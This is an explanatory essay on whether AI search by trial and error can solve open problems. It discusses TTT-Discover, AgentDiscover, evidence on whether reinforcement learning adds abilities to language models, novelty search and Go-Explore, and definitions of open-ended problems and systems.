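Ordinary RL raises the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. For example, one policy might always find hexagon arrangements with a side of 3.95, while another usually produces 4.2 but reaches 3.92 once in a hundred tries. The first has the better average, but only the second can beat Morandi's 3.943. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore designed their training method, TTT-Discover, to favour the most promising attempts. It reached 1.50287 on the inequality for which AlphaEvolve had reached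 1.5053.

Another approach lets the model plan the search without training it further. In *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent, meaning a language model that can write and run code, decides which earlier attempts to revisit and when to give up on an idea. It keeps its attempts in a database, and when it stalls, a fresh session takes over with the same database. The evaluator runs where the agent can't alter it. AgentDiscover lowered the limit in the same inequality to 1.50274 and beat TTT-Discover's published scores on all eight tasks where the two are comparable. These results are weak evidence about whether planning works better than training, because the two systems used different models. TTT-Discover used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, while AgentDiscover used the newer GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and had web access for the inequality.

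On 11 other tasks, Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared AgentDiscover with four systems that used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and allowed each at most 100 candidates. AgentDiscover came first on seven tasks and tied for first on four. But its agent can run experiments before it submits a candidate, so 100 submissions may involve many more than 100 trials. Each result also comes from a single run, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues advise caution about small margins. They also found faults in some evaluators from earlier work. On a signal-processing task, AgentDiscover scored 0.926 with the original evaluator and 0.795 with a corrected one.

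Elaborate search strategies may not add much. In *Automated discovery has no universally superior harness*, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared 30 fixed strategies with equal budgets. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report that none was reliably better than a simple baseline across models and problems, and that the full version of OpenEvolve, an open system modelled on AlphaEvolve, came last. Novikov and colleagues had found that AlphaEvolve did worse when they gave its language model the same initial program every time. But they tested this on only two tasks, and the result shows that building on earlier attempts helps, not that AlphaEvolve's way of doing so is the best.

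A stronger model isn't always worth the extra money. Georgiev and colleagues beat the published limit in the inequality for a few dollars, using many runs of a cheap model, but on a harder problem the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. They also found that a mixture of strong and cheap models sometimes did better than a strong model alone, perhaps because the weaker model's ideas added variety. AlphaGo's designers had similarly found that their search worked better with the weaker but more varied policy.

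### Open problems with an exact test

The hexagon problem is open, because nobody knows the answer, but it isn't open-ended. Before the first trial, people had already decided what an arrangement is, which arrangements are allowed, and that a smaller outer hexagon is better. Nothing the program discovers can change these rules. An open-ended version might ask for an interesting new question about packing, or for an idea that explains why some numbers of hexagons pack so much better than others, and a program can't check either kind of answer by measuring the side of a hexagon.

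Researchers don't always make this distinction. AlphaEvolve and similar systems use a fixed scoring rule that relies on fixed concepts, but Xu and colleagues describe them as achieving "genuine open-ended discovery". They have a point, because the space of possible programs is vast and nobody knows how high the score can go.

Besides the problem and the score, people chose whether to evolve an object, a program that writes it or a program that searches for it. They also chose which primes to test, what advice to give and when to distrust a result. Xin and colleagues expect researchers to spend more of their time on such choices, picking valuable directions, designing good measures and checking validity, while agents do most of the trying. Novikov and colleagues limited AlphaEvolve to problems that a program can evaluate, and note that this rules out tasks that need experiments by hand. The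 success rates are therefore evidence about premise 2, whether a search will reach a better result when a good test exists. They can't show how often people could write such a test for a problem that lacks one, which premise 4 depends on.

Some of the mathematics had value that the score did not measure. In one problem AlphaEvolve built a promising set out of complicated surfaces, which Deep Think had trouble analysing. The evaluator rewarded only the size of the sets, so it took a mathematician to see that the construction contained an idea worth pursuing. The mathematicians simplified the idea by hand, added a probabilistic argument and found a better construction than either AlphaEvolve's or the best one known. Tao wrote a separate paper on the new construction.

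## Whether the search can reach a solution it would recognise

A system with a good test can recognise a solution, but premise 2 also requires it to reach one with the resources available. McCarthy's schedule, which tries every candidate in turn, finds a solution whenever one exists but may take impossibly long. In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published a better schedule that is, in one sense, as fast as any method can be. Its running time shows how much prior knowledge can speed up a search.

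### Levin's universal search

Levin's method runs all possible programs side by side and gives the shorter ones more time. A program that is l bits long gets a share of 1/2^l of the computing time, so a 3-bit program gets one eighth. (The programs use a code in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than the whole.) Whenever a program outputs a candidate, the search tests it. If a 3-bit program needs 10 seconds to produce a solution and have it tested, the search will find that solution after about 80 seconds. In general it takes about

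2^l × t

where l is the length of a program that finds a solution and t is the time that program needs when it runs alone, including the test.

The factor 2^l depends only on the program, not on the size of the problem. So if a short program can solve a whole class of problems quickly, universal search can solve them too, slower by a fixed factor, without anyone knowing the program beforehand. This is why theorists call the method optimal.

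In practice, the fixed factor is usually too large for the search to be practical. If t is one millisecond, finding a 30-bit program takes about 12 days. Finding a 100-bit program takes about 4 × 10^19 years, roughly three billion times the age of the universe, and 100 bits is only about 12 characters of ordinary computer text.

But the length of a program depends on the language. If a language has commands that suit the problem and make the solution 20 bits shorter, the search runs about a million times faster. Choosing such a language takes knowledge of the problem, which universal search otherwise seems not to need.

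### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two search methods do equally well on average after trying the same number of different candidates, if every possible way of assigning scores to the candidates counts equally. The theorem concerns a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. Some people read it as ruling out general methods of search altogether.

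Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1, which gives eight possible assignments of scores. One method tries A and then B. Another tries A, then B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0. Whatever A scores, B scores 1 in half of the remaining assignments, and so does C. Both methods therefore find a 1 within two tries in six of the eight assignments. Every other method does the same, including one that avoids candidates similar to the good ones it has found.

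The theorem holds because almost all possible assignments are noise, where knowing one candidate's score doesn't help predict another's. Real problems are seldom like that. In hexagon packing, for example, moving one hexagon slightly changes the side length of the outer hexagon only slightly, so a good arrangement is evidence that similar arrangements are good too. A method that uses this evidence can beat random search on packing problems. It will do worse than random search on some other assignments, but there may be no reason to solve those.

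Wolpert and Macready's theorem counts against the idea that a test is enough by itself. A search beats chance only if its way of choosing the next candidate suits the problem, and a test that only returns scores doesn't guarantee this. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason to let a coding agent choose its own strategy during a run. But an agent that switches between strategies is itself a search method, so the theorem applies to it too. If it does better than a fixed strategy, that is because its knowledge of problems, which comes mostly from human text, happens to suit the ones it is given.

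### The arithmetic of rare success

Like a well-chosen programming language, a trained language model makes useful solutions more likely to come up. If it writes a correct solution with probability p, a search needs about 1/p attempts on average. With a probability of 1 in 1,000, the search therefore needs about as many attempts as it would to find a 10-bit program in Levin's scheme, even if the solution is several pages long.

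If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. This is good enough for a search with an automatic checker, which can make thousands of attempts.

RL training usually makes far fewer attempts at each problem before an update, commonly 8 or 16. A group of 16 has only a 1.6% chance of containing at least one success. GRPO weights each answer by the difference between its reward and the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every answer fails, all the weights are zero and the group produces no learning signal. If one answer in 16 is correct, it gets a weight of about +3.9 and each wrong answer gets about −0.26.

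Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model most needs to learn from the problems that produce these empty groups. RL works best on problems the model can already solve fairly often.

### Does RL add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more often. Most of the evidence concerns pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

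Training can raise pass@k for small k while lowering it for large k. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the chance to 90% on four problems but lowers it to zero on the other six, pass@1 rises to 36% and pass@256 falls to 40%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with images, using models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. With one attempt, the models did better after RL than before it. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. In one training run, a 7-billion-parameter model changed as follows:

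| Problems | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| Similar, not used in training | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |

The trained models also solved few problems that the original models had not. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a trained model solved 19, and the original model had solved those 19 and four more. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the original had also solved.

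Lucky guesses could distort these counts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the original model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Of the six problems they could judge, five had at least one correct derivation. They also measured how likely the original model was to produce the trained model's answers, and found that those answers resembled the ones it was most likely to give, though they tested only two problems. Unlike RL, training a small model to imitate the written reasoning of a much stronger one raised its pass@k for every k.

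AlphaGo Zero improved from random play, and Yue and colleagues suggest why language models might differ. On their account, there are so many possible texts that RL has to start from a model that already writes sensible ones, so nearly every answer that earns a reward is one that model was already fairly likely to produce.

### Getting the first success

Other researchers replied that RL can extend a model's abilities beyond those it started with, if it gets enough training or a better signal. In the ProRL project, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained for much longer than usual. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL extended what a model could do on tasks where the original performed poorly, especially two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. It adds that such evidence often comes from training on a large mixture of tasks, which makes it hard to tell how a model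 learned a new strategy.

Sun and colleagues therefore built a more controlled test from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote new puzzles in their own programming notation, so a model could not have seen the solutions in its training text. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept every tape that contains a particular sequence of colours. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. If that means 12,800 failures over the 100 test puzzles, its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 1 in 4,000.

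Ordinary GRPO made no progress, because every attempt in every group failed. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of test cases that each program passed. This partial score rose for about 100 updates and levelled off, with almost no programs passing every test. They then switched to rewarding only complete success. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates before rising sharply, and the trained model eventually solved the whole family of problems.

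The number of attempts helps explain the long wait. Each update used 768 programs, so even a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce a success about every 13 updates. The partial score probably took the model from having no realistic chance of success to succeeding rarely.

This is good evidence that RL can teach a model to find solutions that it would not have found in a few hundred attempts before training. But the result depended on a partial score, and the same method failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles. Practice on easier puzzles about matching patterns of colour could replace the partial score in preparing the model for the target family, but practice on similarly difficult puzzles that treated the colours as numbers could not.

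The new skills also had limits. In a separate experiment, the model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It could then combine skills it had practised separately, passing 60–70% of tests on some combinations it had almost never managed before. But it still scored close to zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as special starting positions that make a ball repeat its path exactly.

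Cai and colleagues used a teacher to help models reach a first success. For each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they identified the problems it could not solve in 256 attempts. They then showed it written solutions to 20 problems near that limit, applied RL, and repeated the process twice. On three sets of mathematics problems, plain RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while their method raised it by 9.8 points.

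Plain RL produced large changes in both directions, which the average obscures. It raised one model's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, but lowered another's on a set of 500 competition problems from 73.6% to 55.4%. These results make it hard to accept a general claim that RL does or does not extend what models can solve.

With the teacher's help, the five models solved 226 of the 538 problems they had originally failed, but failed 38 they had solved before. Luck may account for some of the gains. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 23% chance of solving it in a second batch of 256 attempts, even without training. The result is also weaker evidence for trial and error than the Manufactoria result because the models had a teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model extends what a smaller one can solve.

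### The edge of competence

Some of the disagreement comes from testing models on problems of different difficulty. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what the models had seen. The training text was artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They then trained the models with RL on problems of various lengths, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was correct.

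On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 when training used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the original model could occasionally solve. The gain reached 42% and extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, on which the original model almost always failed. Training directly on the hardest problems worked less well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL extends a model's abilities when the model trains on problems at its "edge of competence", which are difficult but still within reach.

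The model also needed some prior exposure to the subject. RL could transfer arithmetic skills to a particular kind of story when such stories made up 1% of the original training text, but not when they made up 0.1% or were absent. These models had only 100 million parameters and the problems were artificial, so the exact thresholds probably don't apply elsewhere. But the experiment is good evidence that RL can build on very rare knowledge but can fail when there is almost none.

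### Why repeated attempts can get worse

If RL does sometimes add abilities, it is puzzling that pass@256 so often falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute this to continued training on problems the model can already solve within 256 attempts. Suppose a model gets one of eight answers to a problem right. If its true chance of success is 1/8, it is practically certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts, so more training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256. The training still makes the model's answers less varied, which can make rare solutions to other problems even rarer.

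Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two other sets of problems rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. This fall does not rule out real gains. During the run, the model learned to solve some problems that the original had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number that the original could solve.

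They then updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. Ordinary GRPO cannot train on these groups because it gives them zero weight, so Chen and colleagues gave every wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average. This made the model less likely to repeat its failed answers, which left more probability for everything else, including correct answers it had not yet produced. On two difficult problem sets, its pass@256 rose above the original model's.

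A refined version of this method matched or exceeded the original model's pass@256 on all four problem sets tested. Most of the gains were tiny. The largest was on the 2025 AIME, where pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems out of 30. These results are stronger evidence that the method avoids losing solutions than that it finds many new ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, a 2026 paper, proposes a similar remedy.

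*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* argues that RL with small groups of samples can easily make a model lose the ability to solve problems it solves only through repeated sampling. It therefore recommends that training preserve the model's original probabilities on those problems and sharpen them only on problems the model already solves often.

### What counts as a new ability

Studies of what happens inside the models have not settled the dispute. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changes which answers a model outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features (patterns of activity) that had no detectable link with reasoning early in RL but a clear one by the end. Both could be right, because a model might acquire some new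 features without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates new abilities by improving the smaller steps from which a long solution is built. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing the solution is about 1 in a million, and 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it completes the solution about 12% of the time. One person could say that RL only sharpened existing skills, and another that the model can now solve a problem that was previously out of reach.

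A language model also gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts the original model could in theory produce anything the trained model does. Whether a solution is "beyond the original model" therefore depends on the number of attempts allowed. Premise 2 is about available resources, so for this purpose a change from one success in a million to one in eight amounts to a new ability. Training can also make some solutions rarer, so for an open problem with a reliable checker, the more varied original model may be a better choice than a trained model that usually gives the same wrong answer.

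These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and mostly problems with known answers. They show that RL can find solutions that were practically out of reach before, provided that something supplies the first successes. For an unsolved problem, there may be no teacher, and people may not know which easier problems would prepare the model for it.

### Targets that mislead

A partial score can give a search a signal to follow, but it can also lead the search away from the solution. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley and his student Joel Lehman evolved neural networks to steer simulated robots through a maze. They compared two selection rules. One favoured robots that got closest to the exit, measured in a straight line. The other, called novelty search, ignored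 the exit and favoured robots whose behaviour differed most from its closest matches. They ran each version 40 times. Selecting for closeness to the exit produced a robot that reached it in 3 runs, and novelty search did so in 39.

Suppose a dead end lies 2 metres from the exit, and the real route first leads to a point 12 metres away. A robot in the dead end scores better on distance than one that starts along the real route, so selection for distance eliminates the robot on the real route. Under novelty search, ending in the dead end scores low once several robots have been there, and a robot that ends up somewhere new scores high even if it is further from the exit.

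Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, stress that novelty search differs from random search because measuring novelty requires information about what earlier candidates did. They also report that novelty search started with two-legged robots that couldn't walk and evolved ones that walked significantly better on average than robots bred for walking.

The maze experiments still needed a test to detect when a robot reached the exit, but that test did not guide the search. Premise 2 is true only if one test can both recognise a solution and guide the search towards it. These experiments show that a measure which is perfectly accurate at the exit can be a poor guide everywhere else. Distance measured along the corridors would have led the robots to the exit, but anyone who could measure it would already know the route.

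### Picbreeder and stepping stones

Stanley came to this idea through Picbreeder, a website he and his students built. It showed visitors 15 related images, and when a visitor chose one, it produced 15 variations of it. In 2007 Stanley was evolving an image that looked like an alien's face when its round eyes moved lower and began to look like wheels. He kept going and ended up with a sports car. He doubted he would have got there if he had set out to make a car. When he traced the history of other interesting images on the site, he found that nearly all had come from images that looked like something else.

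From this he concluded that ambitious goals are usually reached through stepping stones that do not resemble them. His examples include flatworms, which were ancestors of humans and had bodies with matching left and right sides but little intelligence, and vacuum tubes, which led to computers. Someone who judged either by its resemblance to the eventual result would have discarded it. Stanley and colleagues say that conventional evolutionary programs do this when they discard a precursor to wings because it doesn't yet improve the score.

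The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a distant goal is a poor guide to the next step, though nearer goals may still help. The histories of successful images show that indirect routes can work, but not how many failed. People also selected the images on Picbreeder, and Stanley recognised the wheels because he already knew what a car looks like. The history of vacuum tubes fits the narrower claim, because the engineers who developed them had nearer goals, such as better radio equipment. AlphaGo Zero pursued the same goal from its first game to its last, but its opponents were always near its own strength.

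### When novelty is not enough

Novelty search worked well in the maze partly because robots could end up in a limited number of places. If the floor is divided into 100 by 100 squares, there are at most 10,000 places, and a search that keeps reaching new ones will soon find the exit. By contrast, an arrangement of 11 hexagons is described by 33 numbers. Even with only ten possible values for each number, there are 10^33 combinations, nearly all of them useless, so a search for novelty alone could produce new but bad arrangements forever. Novelty search would also have trouble in a maze with no outer wall, because a robot could always do something new by driving further away.

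Someone also has to decide which differences count. Comparing where the robots ended up helped in a maze. If Lehman and Stanley had instead compared the exact timing of each wheel turn, robots could have scored well by wobbling on the spot in new ways. Quanta Magazine raises the practical objection that most people have a particular problem to solve, and a search for whatever is interesting may lead them astray before they solve it. Stanley and Lehman accepted that goals have a place, and then looked for ways to combine them with novelty.

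MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, divides possible solutions into niches and keeps the best candidate in each. Suppose a search for hexagon arrangements has one niche for arrangements whose hexagons all point the same way and another for arrangements with some hexagons turned. The best parallel arrangement so far needs an outer side of 3.95, and the best turned one needs 4.20. An ordinary search would drop the turned one, but MAP-Elites keeps it because it competes only with other turned arrangements. Later changes could then reduce its side to 3.93, making it better than the parallel one. AlphaEvolve's database uses this method.

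The niches reduce the problem of large spaces because the search keeps only the best candidate of each kind, not every new one. But niches can be badly chosen. If the hexagons' orientation has nothing to do with how well they can pack, the search will waste time on kinds of arrangement that don't lead to better packings.

Go-Explore, developed at Uber AI Labs by a team that included Stanley, Lehman and Clune, stores stepping stones in the form of places that a player has reached. Its best-known success was Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a character collects keys in an underground maze full of traps. The method repeats four steps:

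1. Pick a stored state, such as a particular location with a particular set of keys.
2. Return to it by repeating the actions that led there.
3. Try random actions from that point.
4. Store any new state, and replace the old route to a known state if the new one is faster.

Suppose a game has ten rooms, and random play gets through each one 1% of the time. A random player who starts over after every failure would need about 10^20 attempts to get through all ten. A player who can return to the last room reached needs about 100 attempts per room, or 1,000 in total. Ashby found the same saving when each switch showed whether it was right, but here it comes from memory, without any partial score from the game.

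According to Quanta Magazine, Go-Explore beat both the best earlier algorithms and the human world record on Montezuma's Revenge. It also beat human experts at Pitfall!, a game in which no other machine-learning system had scored above zero. But the method depends on returning to a stored state. Repeating the same actions achieves this in a game that always responds the same way, but a chemist can't reliably return to the middle of an experiment like this, and a new attempt may take as many resources as the first. The researchers also chose to describe a state by location and possessions, which suited these two games very well.

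POET, or Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, changes the problems as well as the solutions. Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley used it to evolve two-legged robots together with obstacle courses made of hills, trenches and tree stumps. POET sometimes moved robots from one course to another. One robot had learned to cross flat ground while dragging its knee, and further practice there might only have made it better at dragging its knee. On a course with short stumps it had to learn to walk upright, and when it returned to the flat ground it crossed much faster than before.

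POET thus produces some of the preparation that people had to supply in the RL experiments, including easier problems and problems that teach a skill needed elsewhere. Its designers still decided what a course could contain and what counted as crossing one, so POET could generate endless new combinations of hills, trenches and stumps, but not a different kind of problem.

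## What makes a problem open-ended

A problem is open-ended when the test for judging answers, the range of possible answers or the concepts needed to state an answer are not fixed in advance. People also use the word more loosely for problems that are unsolved, slow to check or controversial, but those pose quite different difficulties for systems that learn by trial and error.

### Five different difficulties

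An unsolved problem can have an exact test, as the hexagon problem does. A mathematical conjecture also has one once someone has written it in Lean, but there, unlike in the hexagon problem, an attempt that comes close earns no partial credit. For such problems, premise 2 is in doubt because the search may fail, but the argument doesn't need premise 4.

Having many good answers is not in itself an obstacle to solving a problem by trial and error. Many different molecules lower blood pressure, for example, and a search only has to find one of them.

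A problem can have a clear test of success even if the test is slow. A drug trial may follow thousands of patients for years, but the investigators write down beforehand what they will measure and what result will count as success. The delay limits how many attempts anyone can make.

A novel is hard to score because two careful readers can judge it differently and may still disagree after rereading it. A developer can average their ratings, but the average measures what those readers liked, which puts premise 3 in doubt.

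The hardest case is a problem whose answer needs a concept that nobody has yet. In the early nineteenth century, physicists knew that heat flows from hot bodies to cold ones, but they had no quantity that expressed this direction. The German physicist Rudolf Clausius worked one out in the 1850s and named it entropy in 1865. When a body at absolute temperature T takes in a small amount of heat Q, its entropy rises by Q/T. Suppose 1,200 joules flow from a large body at 400 kelvin to another at 300 kelvin. The first loses 1,200/400 = 3 units of entropy and the second gains 1,200/300 = 4, so the total entropy rises by 1, while the total energy stays the same. Heat flowing the other way would lower the total entropy by 1, which never happens by itself. Nobody in 1820 could have asked a machine to find entropy, because describing what to look for would have required already having much of the idea.

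| Problem | Test | Time to check an answer | Agreement on what is good | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing hexagons | Exact, and ranks every attempt | Moments | Complete | In place |
| Proving a conjecture | Exact, but only pass or fail | Usually short, with a proof checker | Complete | In place for the statement, perhaps not for the proof |
| Testing a drug | Written before the trial | Years | Broad, with disputes over side effects | Mostly in place |
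| Writing a good novel | None that everyone accepts | Hours per reader | Partial | Mostly in place, though a novel can change them |
| Inventing entropy | Partial at the time | Decades for its full value | Came later | Missing |

The order is only rough, since a drug takes longer to check than a novel. The conjecture is also hard to place, because a problem can have a perfect test and still require new concepts to solve. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but Andrew Wiles's proof relies on concepts that mathematicians developed long after Fermat.

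### Ill-structured problems

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, denied that there is any sharp boundary on such a scale. He listed six marks of a well-structured problem:

1. It has a definite test for solutions, which a machine can apply.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
3. It can represent every move, including moves that the rules forbid but that it might want to consider.
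4. It can represent any knowledge it might acquire about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the world, the solver's description of the effects is completely accurate.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computing.

McCarthy's definition of a well-defined problem requires only a version of the first condition. The full list is so demanding that even problems in formal logic and chess don't satisfy it. Someone stuck on a proof may draw an analogy with another proof, using knowledge that the original problem description didn't allow for. In chess, a best move exists in principle, but a program has to choose the move that scores highest on an approximate measure. Simon concluded, while admitting he was exaggerating slightly, that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised.

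Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem is designing a house. At the start, the architect has no definite test for a good design and no complete list of materials or shapes. But thinking about a house brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, the structure brings to mind heating, and heating brings to mind a definite test, which is whether the rooms stay at 70 °F when it is −5 °F outside. At each moment the architect works on a fairly well-structured problem, while memory, drawings and models keep changing what the problem is. Simon saw the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed battleships, in which some fourteen departments each worked on their own part and then met to settle the conflicts.

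When the work is divided this way, a later decision can undo an earlier one without anyone noticing, and some requirements may never come to mind. Simon nevertheless thought that machines could handle ill-structured problems with existing kinds of mechanism, given a large memory and a way of recognising when something in it is relevant.

This is convincing for houses, where somebody already knows about heating, but less so for entropy, because nobody can recall a requirement that depends on a concept that hasn't been invented. Simon allowed for machines that revise their picture of the world's laws from experience. But he also observed that problem solvers fit new information into the categories they already have, which tends to leave the problem stated as it was.

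### Wicked problems

In the same year, the Berkeley planning theorists Rittel and Webber drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar observations. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), they called problems such as chess puzzles and equations "tame", and social problems such as poverty and crime "wicked". They argued that one can't define a wicked problem first and solve it afterwards, because each way of stating the problem already points to a remedy. If poverty comes from a lack of skills, for example, the problem lies in education, and if it comes from ill health, the problem lies in medicine.

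Three of their ten properties of wicked problems bear directly on the argument from measurable targets. Wicked problems have no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. No test of a solution is decisive, because a policy's effects continue to spread and later harm may outweigh early benefits. Every attempt also has lasting consequences, since a city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then easily remove it. A program can lose a million games of Go without harming anyone, but a failed school curriculum still affects its pupils when they are adults.

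Rittel and Webber also described how people defend a favourite explanation when results contradict it. Suppose a city hires more police to reduce crime, and crime rises. Supporters can say that crime would have risen even more without the extra officers, that an unusual influx of criminals distorted the result, or that it is too early to judge. A trial-and-error search would gain little information from failed attempts if these people scored them.

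Planners have some opportunity to learn by trial and error, contrary to the claim that they have none. Stockholm tried a congestion charge for about seven months in 2006 before its residents voted on whether to keep it. Governments can also pilot a programme in some districts and compare them with others. These experiments are slow and don't settle which effects matter most, but they provide feedback.

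Rittel and Webber's argument about optimisation is stronger. They pointed out that before using an optimising program, a planner must define the possible solutions, the constraints and the measure of performance, and they considered this the wicked part of the problem. Simon agreed that much of the effort goes into structuring a problem, but he thought the mechanisms that solve structured problems could also do the structuring. Rittel and Webber wanted planning to proceed by argument among the people affected.

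### Systems that keep surprising an observer

Researchers also describe systems, as distinct from problems, as open-ended. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, propose that a system is open-ended for an observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. The observer sees the system's products one after another and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's prediction error, or loss, for product T after seeing the first t products. The two conditions are:

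- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ for which the expected value of ℓ(t, T′) is greater than that of ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: for any T, seeing more of the earlier products always lowers the expected value of ℓ(t, T).

A television that shows random noise fails the first condition, because an observer who has learned the statistics of the noise has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it fails the second, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next. Whether something meets the definition also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs might be novel and learnable to an engineering student, but a mouse couldn't learn from it and an alien expert might find nothing new in it.

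However, the definition admits some systems that hardly anyone would call creative, such as a point that moves one step left or right at each toss of a coin. After t tosses, the best guess about its position after T tosses is its present position, and the average squared error of that guess is T − t. Later positions are therefore always harder to predict, and further observation always reduces the average error, so the point meets both conditions. For example, after 10 tosses, the error is 10 for toss 20 and 20 for toss 30. After 15 tosses, the error for toss 20 falls to 5.

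Hughes and colleagues answer that the observer's choice of loss determines what is interesting, so somebody who doesn't care where the point goes should use a different loss. But then the observer has to decide what is valuable, and must also choose the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Earlier measures had similar trouble. Stanley and colleagues recount that Geb, a simulated world of evolving creatures, passed the highest level of a test for open-endedness that Mark Bedau introduced in 1992. But people who watched such worlds could see creatures learn to chase one another and not much else.

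AlphaGo was an open-ended system by Hughes and colleagues' definition, because its successive policies surprised expert players, who could still learn from them. Go is not an open-ended problem, since its rules fix the legal moves and the scoring. Hughes and colleagues accept that AlphaGo was narrow, and they expect POET to stop producing anything new once its robots can cross every terrain. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, began to level off after about a month of training.

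They don't consider language models trained on a fixed collection of text open-ended, because an observer could eventually learn the distribution of that text. They accept that retraining on new data could change this, as could recombining ideas in a prompt and checking them against something outside the model. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) uses nearly the same definition and places current systems on a continuum, with models that have a lasting memory closer to the open-ended end.

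None of this ensures that the products serve anyone's goal. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system applied to mathematics or biology might produce a mass of obscure theorems or useless proteins. They write that directing such a system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended is an unsolved problem.

### Missing concepts and missing tests

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, look instead at what a system would have to do internally to produce such novelty. They identify two gaps between current AI and open-ended intelligence. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing new concepts and keeping them for reuse. Current systems mostly recombine concepts that people supplied. The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping.

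They give the first gap a formal test. Take a family of tasks and a limit on how much searching the system can do. For each task, let L be the length of the shortest solution that the system can find within the limit, or infinity if it finds none. Adding a concept to the system's language counts as a real extension if it meets two conditions:

- Amortised compression: the length of the concept's definition, plus the total of L over all the tasks with the concept, is less than the total of L without it.
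- Feasibility extension: for some of the tasks, L is infinite without the concept and finite with it.

Suppose nine tasks each have a solution of 50 symbols. A new concept takes 40 symbols to define and shortens each solution to 30. The total, including the definition, falls from 450 symbols to 40 + 270 = 310. A tenth task needs 200 symbols in the old language, which is too long for the search to find, but only 60 in the new one, which the search can find. A language that suits the problem speeds up Levin's search in the same way.

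The two conditions don't work well together if read literally. The tenth task makes the old total infinite, so any concept that makes all ten tasks solvable passes the first condition, even if its definition is a million symbols long. If an eleventh task remained unsolvable, both totals would be infinite and the concept would fail, however useful it was. Cao and Yang presumably mean to add up lengths only for tasks that are solvable both with and without the concept, which would fix this. They acknowledge that their definitions need more work.

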